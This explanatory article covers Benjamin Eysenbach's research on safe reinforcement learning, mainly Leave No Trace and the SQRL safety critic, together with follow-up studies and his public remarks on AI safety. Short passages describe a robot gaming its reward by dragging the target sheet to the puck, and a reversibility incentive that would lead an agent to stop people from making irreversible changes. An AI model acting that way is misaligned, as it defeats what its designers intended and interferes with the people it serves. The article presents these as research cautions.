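# Benjamin Eysenbach's Research on Safe and Autonomous Reinforcement Learning

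## Who is Benjamin Eysenbach, and what has he said about AI safety?

Benjamin Eysenbach is an assistant professor of computer science at Princeton University. He works on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a software agent or robot learns from trial and error. Two of his papers deal with safety during learning. In *Leave No Trace*, a robot practises undoing its own attempts. In *Learning to be Safe*, an agent learns to predict failures before it starts a new task. His later work is mostly about agents that learn to reach goals without a hand-written reward for each task, and some of it is about assistants that try to increase a person's control over what happens.

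Eysenbach studied mathematics at MIT and did undergraduate research there in computer vision. He told Schwarz (2024), in *Ben Eysenbach, an expert in reinforcement learning, joins the faculty*, that vision somewhat frustrated him because it could detect that it looked like rain but not determine whether to wear a raincoat. He then spent a year on robotics research at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, where he worked on simulated robots that did backflips and learned to avoid breaking themselves, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Benjamin Eysenbach, PhD*. He then earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Sergey Levine, and joined the Princeton faculty in September 2023. Eysenbach dates his CAREER award, a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for junior faculty, to July 2025. In February 2026 he received a Sloan Fellowship, which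 Schwarz (2026), in *Ben Eysenbach, expert in reinforcement learning, awarded 2026 Sloan Fellowship*, describes as $75,000 over two years for early-career researchers.

### Learning to push a puck

Suppose a robot arm has to push a puck across a table to a painted mark. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the position and speed of the puck. An *action* is a command to the motors. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number given by a formula that somebody wrote. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 when the puck reaches the mark and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position to success or a time limit.

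The robot's objective is the total of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The *Q-function*, written Q(s, a), is a learned estimate of what this discounted total will be if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A robot with good estimates can take the action with the highest Q.

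This can go badly. Suppose a gentle push always brings the puck to the mark in ten steps, so its Q is about 0.35. A hard shove gets it there in two steps half the time and knocks it off the table the other half, so its Q is 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.41, and the robot chooses the shove. A puck on the floor earns 0, the same as a puck short of the mark, so the robot loses only the chance of success in that episode. With these numbers, subtracting a penalty of 0.14 for a fallen puck would be enough to reverse the choice. But the programmer has to think of the penalty first, and the robot normally learns about it by knocking pucks off the table.

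The robot learns its Q-function from *stored experience*. It saves every step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Training draws records from this store and moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy would choose there. Knowledge of success therefore spreads backwards. The estimate rises first for the push that puts the puck on the mark, then for the push before that, and so on. In methods of this kind the same record can serve many times, even if an older and clumsier policy produced it. That matters a good deal when every record costs real time on a real arm.

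In *goal-conditioned* learning, the policy and the Q-function take the goal as an additional input. The robot that pushed the puck to the painted mark can then try for the left-hand corner without a new reward formula. Schwarz explains that Eysenbach's algorithms can take the goal as a single image of the outcome, so you can have a robot set the dining table by showing it a picture of the table as you want it. Eysenbach gave a practical reason for the approach in a later interview with Schwarz, *Without feedback, AI systems learn to explore* (2025). With the usual methods, he said, users write dozens of lines of code to tell the machine when it is 20% or 30% of the way to its goal, and what to do first and next.

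### Why practice is risky, and why somebody has to stand by

The store of experience covers only what the robot has already done. For an action it has never tried, the Q-function's estimate is a guess and may be badly wrong. So the robot has to *explore*, which means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict well, and some of those results will be bad.

In the experiment that Eysenbach discussed in 2025, he, Grace Liu and Michael Tang gave simulated robots one difficult goal, such as putting a block in a box, and no feedback along the way. The robots completed the tasks, and learned faster than robots that had received feedback and instruction. Liu told Schwarz that the way they explored was "almost childlike". The robots played with the block to see how it moved, and in one video a robot dropped the block and then hit it into the box as if it were playing table tennis. This is harmless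 in a simulator, but a physical arm that explored the same way could crack a gripper or send the block across the room. The method's strength is that nobody has to tell the robot what to try, but this also means that nobody can promise in advance what it will do.

Then there is the matter of what happens after each attempt. Standard training assumes that every episode begins from roughly the same starting state. A simulator can restore that state with a line of code. On a real table the arm can usually drive itself back, but the puck stays wherever it ended up, and if it has rolled under a cabinet a person has to fetch it. An outside intervention of this kind is a *hard reset*. If a task took 10,000 episodes and each reset took 30 seconds, somebody would spend about 83 hours putting pucks back. (The figures are only an illustration, but they show why researchers like simulators.)

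The two problems are connected. When a robot reaches a state it cannot get back from by itself, a person has to help, and often something has also broken. *Leave No Trace* therefore treats the ability to return to the start as a stand-in for safety. *Learning to be Safe* instead has the agent estimate the risk of failure directly, using a "safety critic".

### Two different problems called safety

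Both papers concern the damage an agent does while it is still learning. In current debates, "AI safety" more often refers to *alignment*, the problem of whether a capable system pursues what people want. Princeton University's *Princeton AI Alignment Introduction Event*, the announcement of a campus talk by Richard Ngo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, described alignment as getting AI systems to follow people's "intended goals, preferences, or ethical principles".

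The puck robot can learn safely and still be misaligned. It might practise for a month without dropping the puck or needing a reset, yet learn to do the wrong thing because the reward formula was wrong. For example, if a camera judges success by the distance between the puck and the mark, and the mark is on a loose sheet of paper, the robot can earn full reward by dragging the paper to the puck. Conversely, a robot with exactly the right goal might wreck two grippers while learning to achieve it.

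As an agent becomes more capable, accidents from inexperience should become rarer, at least on tasks it has practised, but misalignment can get worse because the agent is better at achieving the wrong goal. The two problems overlap somewhat, since both require somebody to specify which outcomes are unacceptable, and an agent that avoids irreversible states will avoid some bad outcomes whatever its goal is. Still, Eysenbach's two early papers provide evidence that their methods reduce falls and resets, which is not evidence about alignment.

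### What he has said in public

Eysenbach gave his most direct public opinion about his field in *Ben Eysenbach, CMU*, a 2023 podcast interview with the AI company Imbue, when he was a doctoral student. He wanted more effort to go into applying existing methods to new tasks and real problems. He thought this would require researchers to judge papers less on algorithmic novelty and more on the question "did you actually solve some interesting problem?"

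Eysenbach does not turn this into an argument about safety in the highlights Imbue published, although Imbue lists *Leave No Trace* among the papers for the episode. One could make that argument, since work on real problems exposes broken grippers and the need for human resets, and simulators hide both. The other highlights are technical. In one, he describes exploring by picturing every state the agent has visited as a point on a globe, looking for the empty regions ("down near Antarctica"), and giving the agent a goal there. This is an elegant way to gather experience, but it sends the agent to the places where its estimates, including any estimate of danger, are based on the least data. That conflict between exploration and safety runs through all of his work on autonomous learning.

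A year later, in the profile that marked his arrival at Princeton, he told Schwarz that reinforcement learning is "about discovering new strategies". He wanted to scale up the methods so that agents could take on more complex tasks, and asked how to design algorithms that can "discover how to do everything and build anything". These ambitions are about capability. The profile does not discuss what such algorithms should not build or who would decide, but a short university profile would not be expected to, so little can be concluded from the omission.

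The CAREER grant gives a more detailed account of what he is trying to do. Its title is *Unsupervised and Autonomous Reinforcement Learning of Skills*, and it runs from September 2025 to August 2030 with an estimated total of $598,210, according to NSF's *CAREER* record. The project starts from a difficulty with long tasks. If a robot arm needs hundreds of steps to assemble a house and hears only at the end whether it succeeded, it has little way to tell which step went wrong. The abstract from NSF sets out three aims:

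- a unified theory of existing methods, which starts from the observation that self-supervised learning, generative AI and reinforcement learning all have definitions in terms of information and probability;
- an algorithm that discovers a very large repertoire of reusable skills, such as stacking blocks or sorting them, by experiment and without human demonstrations;
- ways to use those skills so that people can direct agents more easily, and so that agents plan further ahead, explore better and become more robust.

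The plan also includes faster simulators, in the hope that tasks which took hours of computation will take minutes. The abstract mentions safety once, giving "safely controlling self-driving cars" as a possible application. None of the three aims is specifically about safety, although robustness is closely related. The word "autonomous" has also changed meaning since *Leave No Trace*, where it meant that the robot could practise without a person resetting it. In the grant, it mainly means that the agent finds its own skills without demonstrations or hand-written code. The Princeton RL lab, which Eysenbach runs, also lists among its interests methods that "propose their own goals and autonomously collect data". In this line of research, such goals are usually practice targets that the agent sets for itself during training, though the phrase might concern someone who worries about alignment.

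The closest thing to a personal aim about safety is in the Hertz Foundation's biography of Eysenbach, according to which he planned to stay in academia after his doctorate, "designing the next generation of safe machine learning algorithms". The biography is undated and written in the third person, and that sentence evidently dates from his time as a student. It doesn't explain "safe". The word probably meant safety during learning, given the simulated robots that learned not to break themselves, but this is a guess.

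Eysenbach has made no known public statement on catastrophic risk from AI, regulation, pauses in development or timelines to very powerful systems. None appears in the Imbue highlights, Princeton's articles about him, the grant abstract, or the news list on his website up to June 2026, which covers papers, grants, talks and tutorials. The outline of a group interview about a prize-winning paper he co-wrote, Latent Space's *[NeurIPS Best Paper] 1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, includes no safety topic. He is also not among the signatories that the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* displayed in October 2024. That one-sentence statement from 2023 calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two of his Princeton colleagues, Elad Hazan and Jaime Fernández Fisac, signed it, as did Anca Dragan of Berkeley, with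 whom he has written papers. All three are also on the faculty list of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*, but Eysenbach is not.

None of this shows what he thinks. Professors apply to join the Future of Life Institute's list, partly to get funding for students who work on existential safety, so he may be missing only because he never applied. People don't sign open letters because they disagree with them, dislike open letters in general, or were never asked. He may also have discussed these questions in a class or lecture. The papers on empowerment include remarks about the risks of powerful AI, but he wrote those papers with several co-authors, so the remarks aren't his alone.

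## How can a robot practise without a person resetting it?

The robot can learn to put things back. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one to attempt the task and the other to return the robot and its surroundings to the starting state. The second policy also works as a safety check, because its Q-function estimates whether it could still return to that state after the next action. Eysenbach was at Google Brain at the time, and he and his co-authors Shixiang Gu, Julian Ibarz and Sergey Levine presented the work in 2018 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

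### Two policies that take turns

The robot that pushes a puck to a mark has two policies, which control the same arm with the same commands. The *task policy* receives more reward the closer the puck is to the mark, while the *reset policy* receives more the closer it is to the puck's starting position. For simulated walking robots, the reset reward was highest when the robot stood upright near its starting point.

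Training then repeats this loop:

1. The task policy proposes an action a in the current state s.
2. Before the arm moves, the program computes Q_reset(s, a), the reset policy's Q-value for that action.
3. If Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min, a threshold that the researchers choose, the arm carries out the action. Otherwise the program makes an *early abort*, which means that the proposed action never happens and the reset policy takes control.
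4. If nothing triggers an early abort, the reset policy takes over when the episode ends.
5. The reset policy gets a fixed number of steps to restore the starting state. If it has failed N times in a row, the program requests a hard reset.

Suppose the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that Q_reset is then the probability that the reset will succeed, so a threshold of 0.4 blocks any action that leaves less than a 40% chance of getting back. (This ignores the discount. With γ = 0.99, a reset that is certain to succeed 50 steps from now is worth only about 0.61, so the rule also counts against slow resets.)

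The threshold stays fixed, but the permitted region grows. At first, the reset policy can retrieve the puck only from nearby, so early aborts are frequent. As the reset policy improves, Q_reset rises for states further out, and the task policy can go there. Both policies can learn from the same stored experience, so a failed push may still help train the reset policy.

Choosing N involves a trade-off. N failed resets don't prove that a state is irreversible, since a better reset policy might have succeeded. With a higher N, a person has to step in less often, but if the puck really is under the cabinet, the arm spends more episodes learning nothing. "Leave No Trace" recommends setting N according to how burdensome a hard reset is.

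### When the estimates disagree

Early aborts depend on Q_reset being right even in unfamiliar states. The authors therefore trained an *ensemble*, a group of Q-functions that start from different random values. Members of an ensemble tend to agree where there is plenty of experience and to differ elsewhere. Suppose three of them give a proposed push values of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.35, and Q_min is 0.40:

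| Rule | Value compared with 0.40 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic: abort only if every estimate is too low | 0.55 (highest) | Push |
| Mean, which the authors call "realist" | 0.47 | Push |
| Pessimistic: abort if any estimate is too low | 0.35 (lowest) | Abort |

In a small gridworld, a maze of squares with traps, the agent explored efficiently only with the optimistic rule. At higher thresholds, the other two rules blocked so many actions that the agent never solved the task. In the continuous robot tasks, the choice of rule made little difference, but using an ensemble mattered more. With a single network, the agent failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many hard resets. Larger ensembles, up to 50 networks, reduced the resets slightly further.

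### What the experiments found

All the experiments were in simulation. In the gridworld, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. The gridworld results come from 10 runs with different random seeds.

The authors ran each robot task with 5 seeds and took the median over the seeds that solved the task. Leaving out failed runs could make a method look better than it is, although they report that every seed succeeded in most experiments. Their baseline was ordinary training with a hard reset after every episode.

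On the *pusher* task, the baseline learned somewhat faster, but the new method eventually reached the same reward with half the hard resets. On *cliff cheetah*, where a two-legged runner can fall off a 14-metre-long cliff, the new method needed about a tenth as many hard resets as the baseline and ended with substantially higher reward. Eysenbach and his coauthors attribute this to early aborts, which kept the runner from wasting practice time at the bottom of the cliff.

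They also varied the Q-value threshold and the number of reset attempts. On pusher, where Q-values could range up to 100, raising the threshold to 80 cut hard resets by 33% with almost no loss of reward. Allowing a single reset attempt led to 64% fewer hard resets than the baseline would have used. Allowing four attempts reduced them by another factor of 2.5 but lowered reward by up to a quarter. These figures don't quite match the main comparison, in which two attempts only halved the resets, but the counts may come from different points in training. On cliff cheetah, more attempts brought hard resets down to nearly zero with no loss of reward.

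Two further experiments show that resetting helps even where nothing can break. In *ball in cup*, the robot must swing a hanging ball into a cup. An agent with only a task policy and no resets never learned to catch the ball from below, because once the ball was in the cup, the agent could collect full reward by keeping it there. The agent with a reset policy learned to drop the ball back out after each attempt, so it kept practising the catch.

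In the *peg insertion* experiment, the task policy pulled a peg out of a hole and the reset policy put it back, a reversal of the usual roles. At first, early aborts stopped the removal when the peg was barely out. As insertion improved, the aborts came when the peg was further from the hole, so each insertion was slightly harder than the last. An agent that practised only insertion, always starting from outside the hole, never improved. This curriculum may be the method's most useful by-product, since it would help even in a simulator where resets take no effort.

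### Is a reversible action a safe one?

*Leave No Trace* starts from the intuition that an action is safe if the robot can undo it. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) had already formalized a version of this idea in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. One of their examples is a robot helicopter that cannot recover on its own if it crashes while learning to fly. They call a policy δ-safe if, when somebody recalls the agent, a return policy can bring it home with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how its world works. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they imposed a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, and tested it on grids and simulated Martian terrain. *Leave No Trace* replaces this planning with a learned estimate of whether the robot can return, which makes the idea usable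 on robot arms and runners but loses the safety guarantee.

The early-abort rule also checks only one action at a time, so Q_min does not limit the risk of an accident over a whole training run. One of Moldovan and Abbeel's counter-examples shows why a list of safe actions is not enough. In their small world, a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same action but differ in how often they use it, so safety has to be judged for the whole policy. In the robot's case, suppose a useful push leaves a 95% chance of getting the puck back. Each push passes a threshold of 0.4, but after 20 such pushes the chance that the robot has never got stuck is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

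A more basic objection is that an arm could hit somebody on its way to the puck and still be credited with a successful reset for putting the puck back. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies the actions of software agents by how far someone can reverse them, warns that an action may cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it. Its classification is meant to be used alongside judgements of severity. Turchetta and colleagues took a similar approach for exploring robots in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), where an action has to satisfy a separate safety constraint as well as leave a way back. Adding a constraint seems the right solution, but somebody has to write it, and *Leave No Trace* was trying to avoid that work.

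Krakovna and colleagues, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), named Eysenbach's method among those that preserve reversibility, and argued that such methods create two bad incentives. The first is *interference*, an incentive to stop people from making irreversible changes, such as cooking eggs. The second is *magnitude insensitivity*, where breaking ten plates counts as no worse than breaking one. The interference criticism has little force against the 2017 experiments, because the robot was alone, but the second criticism does apply, and Eysenbach and colleagues concede much of it. Their algorithm treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They suggest giving each type of reset its own penalty, but did not try it.

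The method can also make the opposite mistake and prevent an irreversible action that the task requires. In a gridworld with two equally rewarding goals, one of which the agent could never leave, early aborts steered the agent to the other. That behaviour is useful when the irreversible outcome is a fall down the stairs, but it would be a problem for a robot whose job is to seal parcels. The method assumes that the robot can get back from at least one of the best outcomes of its task.

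### A danger has to happen first

The other limit the authors acknowledge is harder to fix. The agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. Early aborts reduce the number of accidents, but the agent still has to learn from the first few.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that for some agents the problem never goes away. An *asymptotically optimal* agent is one that, in any environment a computer could simulate, eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. If it gives up on some sequence of actions after n tries, there is a possible environment, consistent with everything it has seen, in which one more try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent would not be optimal in that environment, so to keep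 its guarantee it must go on trying everything.

If one of those sequences destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, that chance is below 1% after 500 tries, and it approaches zero with more. The agent avoids destruction only if it loses access to the means of destruction, which the paper calls incapacitation. The general proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever, but the paper also shows that the known agents of this kind end up destroyed or incapacitated without that assumption. One author recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly, though he never tested it.

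*Leave No Trace* has no such guarantee, and its early aborts are meant to stop the robot from trying some things, so the theorem does not imply that its robots will destroy themselves. It does show that an agent that permanently refuses some actions may miss something better. For a robot arm, caution seems worth that risk.

Mentee, an alternative from Cohen and colleagues, explores only by handing control to a mentor. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this work by guaranteeing high reward in large environments where some mistakes are irreversible, again with a mentor. Both results require a mentor who can be trusted to avoid dangerous actions, and in practice that mentor may well be a person.

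### Shorter trips home, and earlier calls for help

Later researchers improved the two halves of the method separately. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2021) questioned whether the robot has to return all the way to its original starting state. Their algorithm, VaPRL, instead picks the state nearest to that start from which the robot already has a reasonable chance of success. A robot learning to close a door first practises with the door almost shut, then with it open progressively wider.

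In three simulated tasks, VaPRL learned with fewer than 20 resets in total, 500 to 1,000 times fewer than ordinary training. The experimenters fixed those ratios in advance by resetting the ordinary learner every 200 or 400 steps and VaPRL every 200,000 or 400,000. VaPRL also did better than an agent that always returned to the start. It had a few demonstrations to learn from, as did its competitors. The work covers only reversible environments, so it does not deal with the puck on the floor.

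*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) addresses states that a robot cannot recover from. *Leave No Trace* treats a state as irreversible when its reset policy keeps failing, so a robot with a poor reset policy may call for help unnecessarily. The 2022 paper's system, PAINT, instead trains a classifier to predict whether a state is recoverable. It penalises the agent for entering irrecoverable states and requests help when the predicted probability that a state is recoverable falls below 50%.

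The labels come from the person who does the reset. Once a robot is stuck it stays stuck, so the person only has to find the first bad moment, which they can do by repeatedly halving the recording. A stretch of 1,000 steps takes about ten checks. PAINT needed 80 resets on a simulated tabletop task and 124 on peg insertion, significantly fewer than *Leave No Trace*. But PAINT also used 1,021 and 2,083 human labels on those tasks, while *Leave No Trace* used none, so the difference in resets partly reflects a different kind of human effort. Lee's more recent method, in *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments*, tries to recognise irreversible states from how the agent behaves in them, without task-specific knowledge. It needed fewer manual resets than earlier algorithms.

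### Where reset-free learning stands in 2026

The hardest test so far of *Leave No Trace* itself is in simulation. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) built environments with an adjustable trap, such as a force field stronger than the robot's motors. As they enlarged the trap, the robot got caught more often with every reset-free method they tested, and at the largest setting it was trapped almost every time with *Leave No Trace*. When they kept the same layout but weakened the force enough for the robot to escape, the robot was never trapped. The failures were therefore caused by the trap's irreversibility, not by the difficulty of steering around an obstacle.

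The benchmark provides no hard resets, so it is a somewhat unfair test of the published algorithm, which requests one when it gets stuck. But the results do show that early aborts alone are not enough to keep an agent from getting trapped. *Learning to Undo* (2025), by Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, reported over 99% fewer catastrophic failures in two small environments, mainly because of an explicit rollback operation, but that method also got trapped when Shaik and Venkataraman tested it on the benchmark.

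In a tabletop test of Shaik and Venkataraman's learned detector, predicting danger was easier than avoiding it. The detector distinguished recoverable states from unrecoverable ones with a score of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But at a high trap setting, the cube still fell in 95% of runs because it started near the edge, already sliding, and the arm could not reach around to stop it. Even a shield with perfect knowledge did no better, since an early abort only works while the robot can still recover.

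The learned reset has also worked poorly with modern robot policies. *Vision-language-action models* are large networks, trained on many demonstrations, that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CRONOS*, fine-tuned one in simulation with a scheduled reset only once every 32 tasks. Adding a learned reset, an idea they credit to Eysenbach and colleagues, did not improve results over the schedule alone. The robot learned to put objects back as slowly as it learned the task, and it could still get stuck in the meantime.

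A simple script that reset the scene whenever an object had left the robot's reach raised success from 14% to 64%. It also outperformed the other methods when each had a budget of 1,000 resets. The description of the learned reset mentions no early aborts, so this is evidence against only one half of *Leave No Trace*, the learned reset. The script resembles the other half, the request for a hard reset, but it makes the request as soon as an object is out of reach instead of after N failures.

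On real robots, the most successful approach in these studies is to choose tasks that undo each other. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Franka arm practised eight tasks in four pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. A vision-language model identified which tasks were possible given what was on the table, and more often chose those at which the robot had recently done badly. Average success rose from 55% to 71.9% over five runs. In one six-hour session the arm made 456 attempts, and a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average, usually because the robot had dropped something in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

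This is real progress compared with the earlier illustration, which involved 83 hours of putting pucks back, but someone would still have had to stay on hand. The authors acknowledge that they chose reversible tasks and that the robot could already attempt all of them. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a robot can need fewer manual resets and still rely on a prepared workspace, a backup controller or an expert's corrections.

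In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) measured how much of a robot's working time goes to failed attempts. Their home-built arm moved a cube into a tray and back again, using two policies that did not change during the test. One version kept trying while the cube was within reach. The other also called a person after two failures in a row, a rule they modelled on the N in *Leave No Trace*. With this retry limit, the arm spent 36% of its working time on failed attempts, against 27% without it, and needed help twice as often per success. The test covered only five sessions and 51 minutes of robot time, so the difference in wasted time was not statistically significant, and most of the extra human time went on cubes knocked out of reach. The limit may not have helped because two failures in a row were a poor sign that the arm was stuck. After failing to place the cube, the arm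 succeeded on the next try 8 times out of 13, about as often as usual.

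## Can an agent learn what is dangerous before it starts a new task?

An agent can learn what is dangerous before it starts a new task if it first practises where accidents do little harm. A drawback of *Leave No Trace* was that a robot learned about each danger by running into it. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) accepted that an agent has to fail in order to learn, but moved most of the failures to an earlier, easier task, which could take place in a simulator, at low speed or with a person standing by. The agent uses this practice to learn a *safety critic*, a Q-function that estimates the risk of future failure instead of future reward. It then uses the critic to reject risky actions while it learns the real task. The method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), needs no reset policy. Krishnan Srinivasan of Stanford is the first author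 and Eysenbach the second of five.

### Predicting a fall

The agent's only information about safety is a label I(s), which is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode. The authors use this simple label because anyone can see that a robot has fallen, but listing in advance every combination of joint angles and speeds that will make it fall is hard.

By the time the label is 1, of course, the robot has already fallen. The critic therefore has to carry the warning backwards, much as an ordinary Q-function carries back news of success:

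Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ_safe × E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′ and next actions a′. In a failure state the value is 1, regardless of what happens afterwards. In any other state it is the average value one step later, multiplied by a discount γ_safe. For example, if an action causes a fall 20% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent permanently safe, its value is 0.14 with γ_safe = 0.7. An action one step earlier that always leads to this one has a value of about 0.10.

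Most of the paper's tests used a discount of 0.7, far below the 0.99 that is common for rewards. A fall that is certain to happen in seven steps then has a value of only 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, which is below the default limit of 0.1. So the critic warns only about the next few steps, although the paper describes it as estimating the probability of failure. There is a practical reason for a low discount. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trained the same kind of critic and found that too high a discount spread the warning over so many states that safe ones were hard to tell from unsafe ones.

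### Whose mistakes should count?

The risk of an action depends on what the agent does next. A cliff path is fairly safe for a careful walker but dangerous for one who staggers, as a robot does early in training. A critic trained on all the stored experience would rate even careful steps as dangerous, because clumsy steps came after them. But the agent also has to encounter many failures for the critic to learn what leads to them.

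Srinivasan and colleagues addressed this by training the critic on fresh episodes from the *constrained* policy, which is the current policy without the actions that the critic rates as too risky. The estimated risk of a careful step then reflects the careful steps that follow it. During pre-training, the program also favours actions just below the risk limit, because these reveal the most about where the boundary lies.

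The code departs from this when computing the critic's training target. The authors drew the next action a′ from the unconstrained policy because, early in training, the critic assigned nearly every action a high probability of failure and so ruled out most of the safe ones. The critic's estimates therefore partly reflect behaviour that the constraint would have prevented, which probably makes them too cautious.

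### Removing the risky actions

At each step the program sets the probability of every action above the limit ε_safe to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Suppose the policy is choosing among four actions:

| Action | Policy's probability | Predicted risk | Limit of 0.05 | Limit of 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | removed | removed |
| B | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
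| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | removed | 0.30 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The stricter limit leaves only B and D, whose original probabilities add up to 0.35, so B's probability becomes 0.30/0.35, or about 0.86. The average predicted risk is 0.18 without a limit, 0.06 with the looser one and 0.04 with the stricter one.

A real motor accepts a continuous range of commands, so the program samples a batch of actions, discards the risky ones and chooses from the rest. If every action in the batch is too risky, it takes the least risky one. In the experiments, these least risky actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode.

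The new task then begins with the pre-trained policy and critic, a phase the authors call *fine-tuning*. Masking alone would leave a policy that kept proposing action A and kept having to settle for something else. They therefore added a term to the policy's objective:

ν × (ε_safe − Q_safe(s, a))

The *Lagrange multiplier* ν sets how heavily training penalizes risk. Training raises ν while the predicted risk is above the limit and lowers it when the risk is below. With ν = 2 and a limit of 0.05, action A loses 0.5 and action B gains 0.02, so the policy gradually learns to propose B. The programmer chooses how much risk is acceptable and training finds the weight, whereas in the earlier puck example the programmer had to find a suitable penalty for a fallen puck.

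### Three tests in simulation

In the navigation test, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal on the far side of two lava pits, either by a narrow bridge between them or by a longer route around them. Every method tested eventually learned to do this well, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of 1%.

The second test used a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. It learned to run at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. With SQRL, the robot fell about 5% of the time during fine-tuning. With a standard algorithm that had the same pre-training but no safety critic, it fell about three times as often. SQRL also learned faster and more steadily, because the standard algorithm kept trying new policies that made the robot fall and ended the episode early.

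In the third test, a five-fingered robot hand practised quarter turns of a cube and then had to turn it an eighth of a turn further. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the standard algorithm did better at the task itself. The authors attribute SQRL's weaker task performance to an overly cautious safety policy.

They also checked whether the limit controls how much risk the agent takes. In the navigation test, an agent with a limit of 0.05 took the long way round the lava, while one with a limit of 0.20 went straight between the pits. The results were consistent over several trials. This control is useful because dropping a cube is less serious than breaking a leg, so the two should have different limits.

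These failure rates leave out failures during pre-training, which lasted as long as fine-tuning for the quadruped and twice as long for the hand. The comparison between methods is still fair, because they all had the same pre-training. But SQRL mainly moves accidents into pre-training, so it is only worthwhile if pre-training can take place where accidents do less harm. The new tasks were also very similar to the old ones. A critic that has learned about falling at 0.3 metres per second has a good chance of being useful at 0.4, but it would not have learned about a danger that the failure label never covered, such as hitting a person.

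### What the guarantee requires

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that every policy the agent tries during fine-tuning keeps its discounted risk of failure below the limit. The proof needs four assumptions, which they adopt for the analysis and not for the experiments:

- The critic's estimates are exact.
- An action that can cause an immediate failure does so with a probability above the limit.
- The pre-training data cover every state and action that comes up in the new task.
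- In every safe state, some action can lead to another safe state.

The argument is by contradiction. If the agent failed, then by the second assumption its last action before the failure had more than an ε_safe chance of causing it. An exact critic would have rated that action above the limit (if the discount is close to 1), and the program would have removed it. The fourth assumption ensures that the agent has another action to take.

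The second assumption gets the least attention, but the guarantee depends heavily on it, and noisy motors will often violate it. If a robot has a 4% chance of falling at every step and the discount is 0.7, an exact critic estimates its risk at 0.085, so every step passes a limit of 0.1. Yet small risks add up, as they did with early aborts, and this robot will probably fall within 20 steps. Most people wouldn't call that safe, even though the discounted risk stays within the limit, as promised.

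In practice the critic isn't exact either. If it overestimates risk, the agent becomes timid, as the robot hand did. Underestimating risk is worse because it lets dangerous actions through. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this underestimation. Its training rule raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the stored data, so an unfamiliar action looks dangerous until the agent has evidence about it. The paper came out in the same month as SQRL and is easy to confuse with it, but Eysenbach is not an author, although his doctoral adviser Sergey Levine is.

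In five simulated environments, this cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, one of which adapted the ensemble from *Leave No Trace*. But quite a few failures still occurred when the authors set the permitted failure rate to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The authors consider zero failures impossible without a separate pre-training phase, which they did not use.

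The assumption about coverage fails when the new task leads somewhere the agent has hardly practised. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) show how much this can matter in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*. They also used two phases, but first trained a separate safety policy, which then took over whenever a second, exploring policy got into danger. In a task where a cart had to balance a pole, the number of mistakes per run ranged from 0 to 27. One pre-trained safety policy led to no mistakes in three runs, while another led to more than 25 in its worst run, although their pre-training differed only in the random seed.

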